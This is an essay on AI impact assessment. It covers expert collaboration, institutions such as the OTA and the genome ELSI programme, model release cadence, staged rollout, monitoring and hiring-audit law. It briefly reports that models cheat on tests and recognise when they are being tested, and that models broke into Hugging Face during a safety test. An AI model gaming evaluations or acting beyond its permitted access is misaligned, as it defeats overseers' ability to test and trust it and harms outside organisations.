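The most useful rule would therefore require developers to publish only what nobody else can find out, including how much energy they used, where their training material came from, and how many people labelled it, in which countries and on what terms. Reuel and colleagues recommend mandatory transparency along these lines, with standard templates and legal protection for companies that report in good faith. They also warn that such rules could burden small developers and encourage superficial compliance. A short list of figures would limit both problems, since a small company can report its energy use more easily than it can predict its model's effect on democracy.

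Deployers could assess their own uses, with information from the developer, but assessments of single offices tend to miss cumulative effects. If fifty welfare offices each replaced two caseworkers, the developer might see only that its model was writing more summaries. A national statistics office could find the loss of a hundred jobs if it were asked to look and employers told it which work they had given to AI.

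## Bringing technical, social and legal expertise together

The second premise of the sociotechnical argument is that seeing an AI system's effects takes technical, social and legal knowledge together, along with the knowledge of the people affected. For example, a national statistics office could count the jobs that disappear when welfare offices start using AI, but it would take a sociologist to find out how the remaining caseworkers check the software's summaries, and a lawyer to work out whether a claimant could challenge a decision based on a bad summary. Experts who trust different kinds of evidence may struggle to work together, however, and an organisation may not act on what they find.

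### One hiring tool, three kinds of evidence

Suppose a chain of care homes in the EU wants software that scores recorded video interviews with job applicants. The software would reject the lowest scorers, and managers would meet the rest. During a trial, the chain asks an engineer, a sociologist and a lawyer to examine the software.

| | Engineer | Sociologist | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | How often does the software reject suitable people, and does this differ between groups? | How do applicants and managers behave once the software is in use? | Does the software disadvantage an ethnic group, and can the employer justify that? |
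| Preferred evidence | Error rates on many past applications | Interviews and observation | Legislation, past judgments and the employer's own documents |
| Finding | It rejects 18% of suitable applicants who went to school abroad and 10% of other suitable applicants | Of 30 people interviewed, five gave up at the video stage because they did not want a machine to judge their accent | The company never considered a less harmful method |

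The engineer will probably distrust the interviews, and rightly, because even if the 30 people were a random sample of applicants, the true share who gave up for this reason could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. The sociologist can rightly reply that the engineer's test leaves out the applicants who gave up, because someone who never recorded an interview has no score to check.

The lawyer would not treat either result as decisive. The error rates help show that the software disadvantages an ethnic group, but the employer can still try to justify using it as a proportionate way to find good staff quickly. The outcome of a dispute would probably depend on whether a less harmful alternative would work.

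The experts may also disagree about the remedy. The engineer could equalise the error rates by giving applicants who went to school abroad a lower pass mark, but the lawyer might object that treating people differently because of their origin is itself discrimination. The sociologist might want to record that rejected applicants found the process humiliating, even if it was lawful. A lawyer whose job is to defend the company may prefer that nobody writes this down, because an applicant could use it in court, so the company would do better to give the assessment to a different lawyer.

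The experts learn most when one of them follows up another's finding. After hearing about the interviews, the engineer checks the application records and finds that 22% of applicants schooled abroad leave at the video stage, compared with 9% of the others. If suitable applicants leave at the same rate as the rest of their group, 64 of every 100 suitable applicants schooled abroad reach a manager, compared with 82 of every 100 others. Cutting the software's error rate for applicants schooled abroad from 18% to 10% would increase the number who reach a manager only from 64 to 70. The lawyer can then ask why the company does not offer a telephone interview with a person, which might help these applicants more than any change to the model.

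### Evidence from forms and teams

Benoit Deshaies and Dawn Hall, who help oversee Canada's scored questionnaire, told the World Privacy Forum in 2024 that assessments improve when legal and subject experts work with IT staff. IT departments often ran the early assessments. Deshaies suggested that computer specialists with no background in law or social effects may be ill-equipped for the work, and Hall said broader teams had improved the immigration department's assessments.

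Both officials know the scheme well, but this is their own judgement, and several things changed at once. By 2024 departments had five years' practice. The questionnaire had also improved. Since 2023 it has required departments to analyse effects by gender, age and other characteristics. When the immigration department published this analysis for a work-permit tool, outside lawyers discovered that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. The new requirement may have improved that assessment as much as having a better team did.

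*Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, the 2023 classroom study, examined what forms can do by themselves. In one 80-minute class, 38 students in teams of three or four played a machine-learning scientist, a product manager and at least one user representative. Each team completed a form from Canada, Microsoft or a council of US government technology officials. Half the teams assessed a general-purpose video chatbot, and the other half the same technology used to screen job candidates.

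Half the students changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product. Their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Afterwards, some students listed effects that nobody had mentioned before, including job losses. The forms influenced what students noticed. Five students added stereotyping to their main concerns, and all five had used Microsoft's form, which includes a question about it.

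The experiment had no comparison group that discussed the products without a form, and the researchers did not test whether the changes in ratings were statistically significant. The experiment also did not test mixed expertise, because every student had studied machine learning and no team had a lawyer. Playing a user representative does not give a student a real job candidate's knowledge. A form can remind people to consider stereotyping, but they cannot learn discrimination law from it in 80 minutes. One participant reported that the technical members of the team did not know the terminology in the legal questions.

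### Obstacles inside companies

The best evidence on why companies struggle to combine expertise comes from *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2024), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers, nearly all of whom worked at technology companies and published academic papers. These researchers and 16 people with experience of impact assessments or responsible computing then helped to design an assessment form. Four factors influenced whether the 25 interviewees addressed the social effects of their work.

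Many researchers believed that their work affected society only through products, yet they often did not know whether or how a product team would use it. Confidentiality agreements between teams kept one researcher from finding out. Another said that once a product team takes the results, "you basically lose control". Many concluded that the product teams should be responsible for any harm. This is understandable, but a product team may not know about a weakness that the researchers never wrote down.

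Company culture also rewarded speed and enthusiasm. A junior researcher worried that people, especially under-18s, might misuse a face-swapping program, but said nothing because the manager was excited about it. Some researchers did speak up, with little effect. One described a team that disregarded the research group's guidelines when it built facial recognition into a tool for the company's own workers. The team could do this without consequence because it reported to a general manager outside research. Another researcher said that earlier layoffs of AI ethics staff had discouraged colleagues from raising possible harms with their managers.

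Misconceptions were the third factor, and the strongest reason to doubt that hiring a few social scientists will be enough. All but two of the 25 confused the social effects of their research with research integrity or the welfare of the people they studied. People working in sociology and responsible AI made this mistake too. Others assumed that somebody else would prevent any harm. A researcher at a financial technology company relied on its security engineers and lawyers, but later identified possible accidental misuses while working through the draft form.

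The fourth factor was a lack of established processes. Teams held formal sessions to think up a project's benefits but discussed its harms in what one researcher called "side chatter". Lawyers tended to get involved when the company was about to release something. A researcher who met them to discuss an image-captioning model said it felt as if "we needed a translator despite both speaking English". Academic conferences had tried to help by asking for statements on social impact, but 16 of the 25 said they started thinking about these only near the deadline.

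The interviews date from the summer of 2023, and companies may have reorganised since. Deng and colleagues also recruited partly through their own contacts, and all three did the work at Microsoft Research, so the sample may lean towards people who already cared about the subject. That makes their confusion about social effects more striking. The obstacles mostly concern who has authority and what earns a promotion, and a joint workshop would not change either. One interviewee thought the way to influence product teams was through compliance programmes or the teams' performance targets. For the care-home company, that could mean requiring a written answer to the sociologist's findings before anyone switches on the hiring software.

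### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had an office that routinely brought disciplines together, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Congress set it up in 1972, when many members felt they depended too heavily on the executive branch for technical advice. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, governed the office. According to the OTA's *The Assessment Process*, the staff of about 200 included engineers, economists, and physical, life and social scientists. About 40% of the researchers were recruited temporarily for particular studies.

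A major study usually took one to two years. For each one, the Office assembled a panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Staff sought a wide range of views and did not try to make the panel agree. The staff alone were responsible for the conclusions, and their reports set out options for Congress without recommending one.

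The Office produced about 750 studies and other papers before Congress stopped its funding in 1995 as part of a drive to shrink government. Its budget that year was $21.3 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) collects the arguments for and against it. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the budget, said it duplicated other agencies' work, although he admitted it had done a good job. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* notes that critics had worried about duplication since Congress first discussed creating the Office. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained that reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Some Republicans also considered the Office biased, especially after it criticised President Reagan's missile defence plans.

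Erica Goldman, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026), offers the simpler explanation that too few members used the Office. Both parties had come to trust it, but it wasn't useful to enough members when they needed it. The rules probably contributed, because only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study. An ordinary member had no direct way to request one and so had little to lose when the Office closed.

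Employing social scientists did not guarantee good social analysis either. A report for the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, criticised the Office for identifying ethical and social implications inconsistently and for failing to draw on the informed views of lay people. One former staff member called the criticism about public participation "outrageous", while another accepted that the effort had sometimes fallen short.

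Congress is now considering a bipartisan bill, introduced in late October 2026, to create a successor called the Congressional Office of Technology (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Scientists and engineers from universities or industry could join it for up to a year, and it would have to answer questions within two weeks. The deadline should increase demand from members, who can use an answer that arrives before a vote. But two weeks is far too short to interview people affected by a new technology, though it is enough to summarise existing research. The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, less than a fifth of the old Office's final budget after adjusting for inflation.

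### The genome project's ethics programme

The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, gave social and legal research a guaranteed share of its money. James Watson, the first head of the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced the idea at a press conference in October 1988. According to *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022), the programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) received 3% of the NIH research centre's budget at first and 5% from 1991. Congress made 5% the legal minimum in 1993. By the end of the 1999 financial year, the NIH and its partner in the project, the Department of Energy, had spent about $76 million on this work.

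The money supported a field whose members have produced thousands of articles, books and other materials, but it did not give them power over the project. Thomas Murray, a member of the programme's working group, warned in 1992 that experts "lack the moral and political authority to decide what ought to be done". Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, reports that some observers suspected the programme was a "political tax" that Watson paid so that the science could continue. Watson later gave this suspicion some support when he said of the programme, "It kept us from being attacked", a remark quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health* (2007).

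Hanna also thought the working group had too narrow a range of members. The group concentrated on privacy, fairness and the safety of genetic tests, and paid less attention to commercial interests and scientists' conflicts of interest. A group that combines law, ethics, genetics and medicine can therefore still miss an important subject if nobody in it knows much about business.

The group's lack of independence became clear in 1996. Francis Collins, who had replaced Watson, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. Its chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned, complaining of interference in its budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be limits because it was not a free-standing commission. Later that year, outside reviewers concluded that the group's mandate was too broad for any single body,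 and recommended that a separate federal committee make policy. The remaining members resigned. In 2003 the programme's advisers wrote that the genome institute had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies".

The complaint that the programme produced papers instead of decisions therefore describes its powers fairly but understates its influence. *Challenges and opportunities for ELSI early career researchers* (2016) credits the field with several policy changes, and research can influence a law years later even if nobody had the power to stop an experiment. But a company that copied the model for AI, by giving 5% of its research budget to university sociologists, should expect a good deal of useful research and very little effect on a release due next month.

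The guaranteed share did protect the programme, which was still receiving $23.5 million in 2023, according to ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). The Office of Technology Assessment had direct access to decision-makers, but they could close the Office by leaving it out of a spending bill. Institutionalising joint assessment of AI would require both secure funding like the genome programme's and access to decision-makers like the Office's.

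### One team or separate reviews

A manager might reasonably worry that a mixed team will be slow and will settle on wording too vague for any member to object to. The alternative is to commission separate technical, social and legal reviews and have one named person read all three and decide. The specialists could work at the same time and meet the standards of their own fields. Their disagreements would stay visible, and everyone would know who was responsible for a bad decision.

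A mixed group can avoid compromise language if its members don't have to agree, and the Office of Technology Assessment never asked its panels to do so. The US National Academies, which also advise the government, generally seek a consensus recommendation. Jon Peha, a professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, argued that members of Congress often want a trustworthy account of their options instead. The Office was slow, which participants in a 2018 workshop blamed on its comprehensive studies and rigorous peer review. Separate reviews of the same depth would also take a long time.

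The hiring example shows a more serious weakness of separate reviews. The decision-maker would receive the sociologist's interviews alongside the engineer's error rates, but the engineer would not have known to check how many applicants left at the video stage. The decision-maker would have to spot the connection and ask the engineer to check. Only someone who understands all three reports could do that, and the researcher's wish for a translator suggests that such people are scarce. A personnel director who already wants the software could also rely on whichever review is most favourable.

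The best arrangement probably combines joint and separate work. The three experts would meet at the start to agree on what they are examining, and again when they have early findings, so that each can follow up what the others have noticed. They would then write and sign separate conclusions. One person would make the decision and would have to explain in writing why any of those conclusions did not change it. For the care homes, this adds two meetings and a search of the application records. A small employer buying a simple tool could manage with one assessor who knows when to consult a lawyer.

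None of this evidence comes from comparing mixed teams with separate reviewers examining the same system. Such an experiment would not be difficult. Several groups of each kind could assess one hiring tool before its launch, and researchers could then check which groups had predicted the problems applicants later had. Canadian departments would be a sensible place to try this because they already have to find expert reviewers for many of their assessments.

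## Release speed and assessment speed

A mixed team needs time to compare early findings and follow them up, and the developer may replace the model before the team finishes. The third premise of the sociotechnical argument is that advanced systems reach users so soon after developers build them that effects begin before outside institutions respond. It is easy to check when models are released but harder to tell whether their effects arrive as quickly.

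### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they do not yet know which of its effects will matter. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the car. In the car's early years, a British royal commission thought its worst problem was dust from untarred roads. By the time exhaust fumes and congestion became serious worries, whole suburbs depended on driving.

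Collingridge's dilemma is easily confused with the pacing problem, which is that technology changes faster than the law. A parliament that could pass laws immediately would have no pacing problem, but it would still face the dilemma because it would not know what to put in the law. The law can also lag when a harm is already known. European regulators know that credit-scoring software can discriminate, but the duty to assess its effects on rights will not apply until December 2027, and more research would not bring that date forward.

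Faster lawmaking helps with the pacing problem. Addressing the Collingridge dilemma requires learning about a technology's effects sooner or keeping the technology easy to change. Collingridge favoured choosing technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct.

Developers can easily withdraw some AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Three days later the US government, citing national security, barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic cut off access for all its customers. It began restoring access about two weeks later. But a developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and withdrawing a model does not bring back the caseworkers whom a welfare office dismissed after buying it.

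### A new model every ten weeks

OpenAI's releases are easy to time because its models are numbered. The table lists its main GPT models since early 2025, leaving out its separate reasoning models, the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and smaller or cheaper versions. OpenAI's dated list includes GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the date for GPT-6.2 Astra.

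| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 115 |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

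OpenAI has been releasing main models at a fairly steady rate, with an average gap of 70 days overall, 72 for the 2025 releases and 68 for those in 2026. Customers who use the cheaper versions have had less time to adjust. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.2 Sol seven weeks after that.

The number of releases does not measure how much each one changes. The research group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If OpenAI has sped up in the same way, each of its releases now brings a bigger change, even though they still come ten weeks apart.

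Suppose several kinds of assessment and lawmaking had all begun on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. In the next table, the two-week technical test is illustrative, and the other durations come from real cases.

| Work | Duration | Finish | Newer main models by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical test | Two weeks | 21 August 2025 | 0 |
| Written consultation | 60 days, as for the EU's draft template for rights assessments | 6 October 2025 | 0 |
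| Consultation with claimants | About six months, as in Amsterdam | February 2026 | 2 |
| Fieldwork in schools | More than eight months, as for the project that measures children from photographs | April 2026 or later | At least 3 |
| Changing an existing law | About eight months, as for the EU's Digital Omnibus | April 2026 | 3 |
| Major study by the Office of Technology Assessment | One to two years | August 2026 or later | At least 5 |
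| Passing a new law | More than three years, from the proposal of the EU AI Act to its entry into force | Late 2028 | 7 already |

Starting from GPT-5's release slightly favours the assessment, because OpenAI then waited unusually long before releasing GPT-5.1. If the written consultation had begun when GPT-5.1 came out in November, GPT-5.2 would have been released halfway through it.

More money or staff could shorten some of this work, because more testers can try more questions and software can sort a million conversations in the time a researcher takes to read a few hundred. But researchers have to wait for exams to find out whether pupils who use a chatbot do better in them. Four new models would have come out during a study that began in September 2025 and ended with the school year in June 2026. Effects on jobs also take time to appear, because an employer may use AI for months before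 deciding not to replace someone who leaves.

The International AI Safety Report, which reviews evidence for policymakers and is backed by 30 countries, has had the same trouble. Its first edition came out in January 2025, and its leaders began publishing updates between annual editions later that year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl cite a study of the software tasks that AI could complete half the time. Between January and August, the length of these tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. The evidence on society was much less clear. Effects on the labour market as a whole were limited, and studies of productivity had conflicting results. They explain that people need time to fit AI into their work, and researchers then need time to collect and analyse the data. Publishing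 more often gets existing findings to policymakers sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to study AI's effects on jobs.

### Testers with days instead of weeks

Technical tests are the easiest to fit between releases, but outside testers lack time even for these. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several teams often share one connection to the model with a usage limit, so they may be unable to finish a large test even if they work all night.

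The report does not give the number of testers affected or their average time with a model, and testers have an interest in asking for more access. But they are well placed to know how much time they get. Their complaints are mainly about tests for dangerous abilities such as hacking. Assessing social effects would be harder to fit into a few days, because researchers would have to recruit people and watch them use the model.

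More time for assessment would not solve every problem. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. A longer test might therefore only produce more evidence about how a model behaves in tests. Observing what it does for real users who have given permission would avoid part of this problem.

### When an update overtakes the assessment

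An assessment can go out of date before anyone reads it. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops, tasks that the model abandoned too soon and confusing answers. OpenAI believed that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements. If so, some of their criticisms were about a version that customers never received, and any praise for that version would have been just as unreliable.

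Deployers face this problem again with each update. Suppose the welfare office uses a general-purpose model to summarise claimants' files, and tests it on 300 old files. The model leaves out important medical evidence in 12 of them, spread across many kinds of illness. After an update, it leaves out such evidence in only nine, but in seven of those the missing evidence is a psychiatric report. The new version is more accurate overall but may be worse for people with mental illness. The office would miss this if it relied on the earlier test results or compared only the totals.

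The office would not have to repeat its whole assessment after an update. An update can change error rates, the kinds of mistakes the software makes and how persuasive a wrong summary sounds, but it does not change who can reverse a decision, whether claimants know that software summarised their file, or whether the law allows the office to use the software. The assessment would be much easier to revise if the office kept these two sets of findings in separate parts.

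### Effects before release

A review just before release comes too late to affect what happens while the developer trains and tests the model. Developers also use models in their own work before releasing them. OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", so it must have been doing useful work inside the company before then. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety test, so the test harmed an outside organisation. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argued that release to outsiders is "no longer the important barrier for harm".

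This is a strong reason to begin security testing during training, but a weaker one to begin social assessment then, because a model that only the developer can use is not yet tutoring children or summarising benefit claims. Effects on work are an exception, because the developer's own staff are often the first people whose jobs a new model changes. Studying them could give early evidence about employment, but the findings would apply poorly to caseworkers, since the developer's staff are unusually skilled with AI and can ask the model's designers for help.

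### Releasing in stages

A developer can give a model to a few users first and wait to see what happens. OpenAI released part of its early model GPT-2 in February 2019 and the full version that November, a gap of nearly nine months and long enough for Amsterdam's consultation. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organisations would get the model immediately and all paying ChatGPT users within days. OpenAI began a general rollout of GPT-6 on 7 October, about five weeks after the first announcement.

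A few days with real customers can reveal obvious faults that testers missed. But the first users are usually companies and paying subscribers, who may have little in common with someone trying to understand why their claim was refused. A small group is also not enough to show effects that depend on scale, such as changes in translators' pay once most of their clients have the model.

Staged release would be more useful if the developer announced in advance what finding would delay the next stage. For example, it could promise to wait if the model gave noticeably worse benefits advice in some languages. If no finding could delay the next stage, staging would only determine when people get access.

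### Reassessing after a defined change

Canada's directive and Article 27 of the EU AI Act both call for the assessment to be updated after relevant changes, but somebody has to decide which changes are relevant. Version numbers are a poor guide, because even a small update can change the mistakes a model makes.

Measurable triggers would be better. The welfare office could run its 300 files through every new version and reopen the assessment if omissions rose above 5% or clustered in one kind of case. It could also reopen the assessment if caseworkers checked the original files half as often as before, or if managers gave the software a new task. If checking each summary took ten minutes, each test would take 50 hours, so two people could finish it in a week, which fits easily between main releases.

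The office would still detect only the kinds of error it had thought to look for. It would need to replace some of the files regularly, because claimants' circumstances change and because a vendor that knew the test could tune its product to pass.

### Assessing a class of uses

An organisation could assess a use, such as "summarising a claimant's file for a caseworker who makes the decision", instead of assessing GPT-5.4. Most of its findings about notice, appeals and staffing would then still apply if the model changed. Fifty welfare offices could share the main assessment, each adding a short section on its own staff and claimants. They could also switch to another developer without starting again.

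This is probably the best way to stop assessments from going out of date so quickly, because the ways of handling a benefit claim change more slowly than the models. But new abilities can change what an office uses a model for. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for filling in online forms and updating customer records. An office that bought such a model to write summaries could soon have it entering decisions and sending letters too. The definition of the use should therefore include what the software may do without a person, and the office should need a new assessment before letting it do more.

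A class can also be too broad. "Using AI in welfare" would cover both a translation tool and a fraud score, which can harm claimants in very different ways. And if people start using a model for something nobody anticipated, no assessment will cover it.

### Monitoring after release

Some harms are too rare to show up in a test of reasonable size. Suppose the software causes the office to wrongly stop payments to one in 1,000 claimants. A test of 300 cases would have about a 26% chance of including at least one such mistake, and the office would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance. But at 100,000 claims a year, the mistake would happen about twice a week, so the office could discover the problem within a month or two simply by recording successful appeals.

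Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that other harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or the loss of a skill, can build up over months, so a fixed test of the model's answers before release cannot detect them. They draw a comparison with medicines, which regulators keep monitoring after approval because trials miss some long-term side effects.

Monitoring is not routine, even in medicine. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of AI-based tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release. They also cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI they used for accuracy, misuse and changes in performance. Their evidence that harm is growing is less convincing. Documented incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, but more people were using AI, and more may have been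 reporting incidents. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet shown that AI stops learners from acquiring skills.

The office has to prepare for monitoring before launch. It has to know how many payments it wrongly stopped under the old process, or it cannot tell whether the software made things worse. It should also keep enough staff who can read a full file, so that it can return to the old process if necessary. This follows Collingridge's advice to keep mistakes easy to correct. Monitoring would not protect the first claimants harmed, so it cannot replace an assessment before launch.

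### Slowing releases

Developers could also release less often. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

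Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance. The wait covers one kind of internal use that a review at release would miss.

Neither measure is meant to allow time for a social assessment. Two weeks might be enough for a technical test. Six weeks is shorter than the Commission's written consultation and less than a quarter of the time Amsterdam's claimants took. People keep using Anthropic's existing models during the delay, so it could help researchers catch up with those models' effects, but only if someone uses the time to study them.

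The delay shows that a leading company can decide to slow down. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, which suggests that investors were not alarmed, although a newly listed company's share price can move for many reasons.

A delay by one company achieves little if a welfare office can buy a newer model from a competitor. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and testing across the industry and govern its pace. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian governments might then build advanced AI first. Delaying every model until researchers had measured its effects on jobs would be impractical, because many of those effects begin only when people use it. Delay makes more sense when assessors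 can say what they will learn during it, such as whether a known fault affects people who speak a particular language.

### The slow-adoption argument

The strongest challenge to the third premise comes from researchers who think AI's effects will arrive much more slowly than the models do. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people or organisations adopt the products, and use spreads through society. Each stage has its own speed, and they expect the last to take decades.

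Their main historical example is electricity. Factories saw little benefit from it for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. They also cite a study that found 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, or 12 to 84 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week. They argue that safety concerns and regulation slow adoption further in areas where mistakes are dangerous.

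Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still hold that the pace of human and organisational change limits the speed of AI's effects more than the pace of progress in capabilities does. But they expect AI to transform society and want serious reform of the institutions that will have to manage it. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving existing arrangements for their own sake.

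The argument fits much of what public bodies do. The school photograph project, for example, took much longer to get access to schools than to build its first model. A welfare office has to find money, sign a contract and train its staff before new software affects many claimants. That gives it time for an assessment, even if OpenAI releases new models in the meantime.

It fits individuals less well, because a person can confide in a chatbot every night without going through a procurement department. ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch and 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly warn that counting users exaggerates how much people rely on AI, but a rare harm among hundreds of millions of users can still affect many people. The figure for working hours is also more than two years old and leaves out AI use outside work.

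Slow adoption also protects an organisation mainly when it first introduces AI. Once its software is connected to a developer's model, the next version can arrive without a new decision to adopt it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4.5 from some ChatGPT subscriptions the same day. An office might therefore take two years to adopt AI and then have ten weeks to examine each new version.

### What would settle the question

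Researchers could test the third premise by collecting dates for a range of uses, including companion chatbots, tutoring software and tools that summarise benefit claims. For each, they would record when the model came out, when people began using it heavily, when someone first documented a serious harm, and when an independent assessment appeared. They should measure heavy use in hours or decisions, because millions of people can open an account and hardly use it. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure specific benefits and harms and to study labour market disruption. Their work could supply some of these dates. Developers would have to supply other data, such as how long customers use each version.

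Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right if serious harms usually appear years after heavy use begins, because institutions then have time to assess most systems. The premise is right for uses where serious harms usually appear within a few months, before a consultation or field study could finish.

The researchers should include older, slower-moving systems as a comparison, because an assessment can be late for reasons unrelated to release speed. Canada's immigration department used its visa triage software for more than three years before publishing an assessment. If assessments of older systems are just as late as those of new chatbots, slower releases would do little to fix the delay, and governments would do better to require the assessments and pay for them.

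## Who assesses, who enforces and whether decisions change

Requiring and funding an assessment achieves little if the organisation then does what it had already planned. The fourth premise of the sociotechnical argument is that a timely assessment can change what a developer builds or releases. Whether it does depends heavily on who carries out the assessment and who can object to the result, because the organisation that knows most about a system often has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding.

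### How a company absorbs a legal duty

Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) examines what happens when companies have to assess their own systems. Suppose a law requires a company to consider how its hiring software could harm applicants. The company gives the job to its compliance department, which produces a form, a training course and a signature box. Staff soon learn what to write to get the signature. Selbst calls this "legal managerialism", the tendency of organisations to reinterpret a legal duty to fit their existing priorities, which in a company are mainly efficiency and profit.

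Scholars have found that business interests can shape how companies comply with other laws. Lauren Edelman found that American employers talk more about diversity than about discrimination, because they can more easily give business reasons for diversity. Ari Waldman found that companies take data security more seriously than their customers' privacy, because security has a clearer effect on profits. Edelman also found that judges may treat a company's compliance offices and training courses as evidence that it obeys the law, even if these have done little for its workers.

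Business routines can also help. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argued that companies take privacy more seriously once it is part of their ordinary risk analysis. A bank that already reviews its bad loans every month could review its wrongly refused applicants at the same meeting.

Selbst separates two aims of impact assessment. One is to make designers think about harm while they can still change the design, which Selbst expects to work only in companies that want to do more than comply. The other is to create records that regulators and the public can learn from. This second aim is more realistic, because regulators can learn a good deal even if only some companies keep honest records. But the companies with the worst systems have the most reason to write very little, so the records could make the industry look better than it is.

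### Candour and publication

Companies may be less candid in assessments that will be made public. A designer who expects only colleagues and a regulator to read an assessment can admit that nobody tested the software on people with strong accents, but a lawyer will probably remove that admission if the assessment is going on the company's website. European data protection assessment encourages candour by letting companies work with the regulator without publishing anything, while American environmental assessment favours publication, so anyone can read and criticise a draft.

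Selbst thinks accountability matters more than publication, and suggests that regulators could read companies' full assessments and publish the general lessons. But a regulator who works closely and privately with companies may come to adopt their point of view. Publication doesn't guarantee accountability either, since nobody could make Facebook act on its published report about Myanmar.

As a workable compromise, companies could send the full assessment to a regulator and publish a shorter version with the error rates, the effects on different groups and the changes they made. The regulator could check a random sample of the short versions against the full ones. A law could also stop claimants from using a company's honest admissions against it in court, but such protection can easily go too far. In a discrimination case, the best evidence may be a record showing that the employer knew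 of a less harmful method and rejected it.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get a yearly independent audit of certain software that they use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The audit is much narrower than an impact assessment because it only has to look for differences by sex and by race or ethnicity.

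The main result is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If the software selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7, which is below the regulators' 80% rule of thumb. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish such a result but does not forbid it.

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

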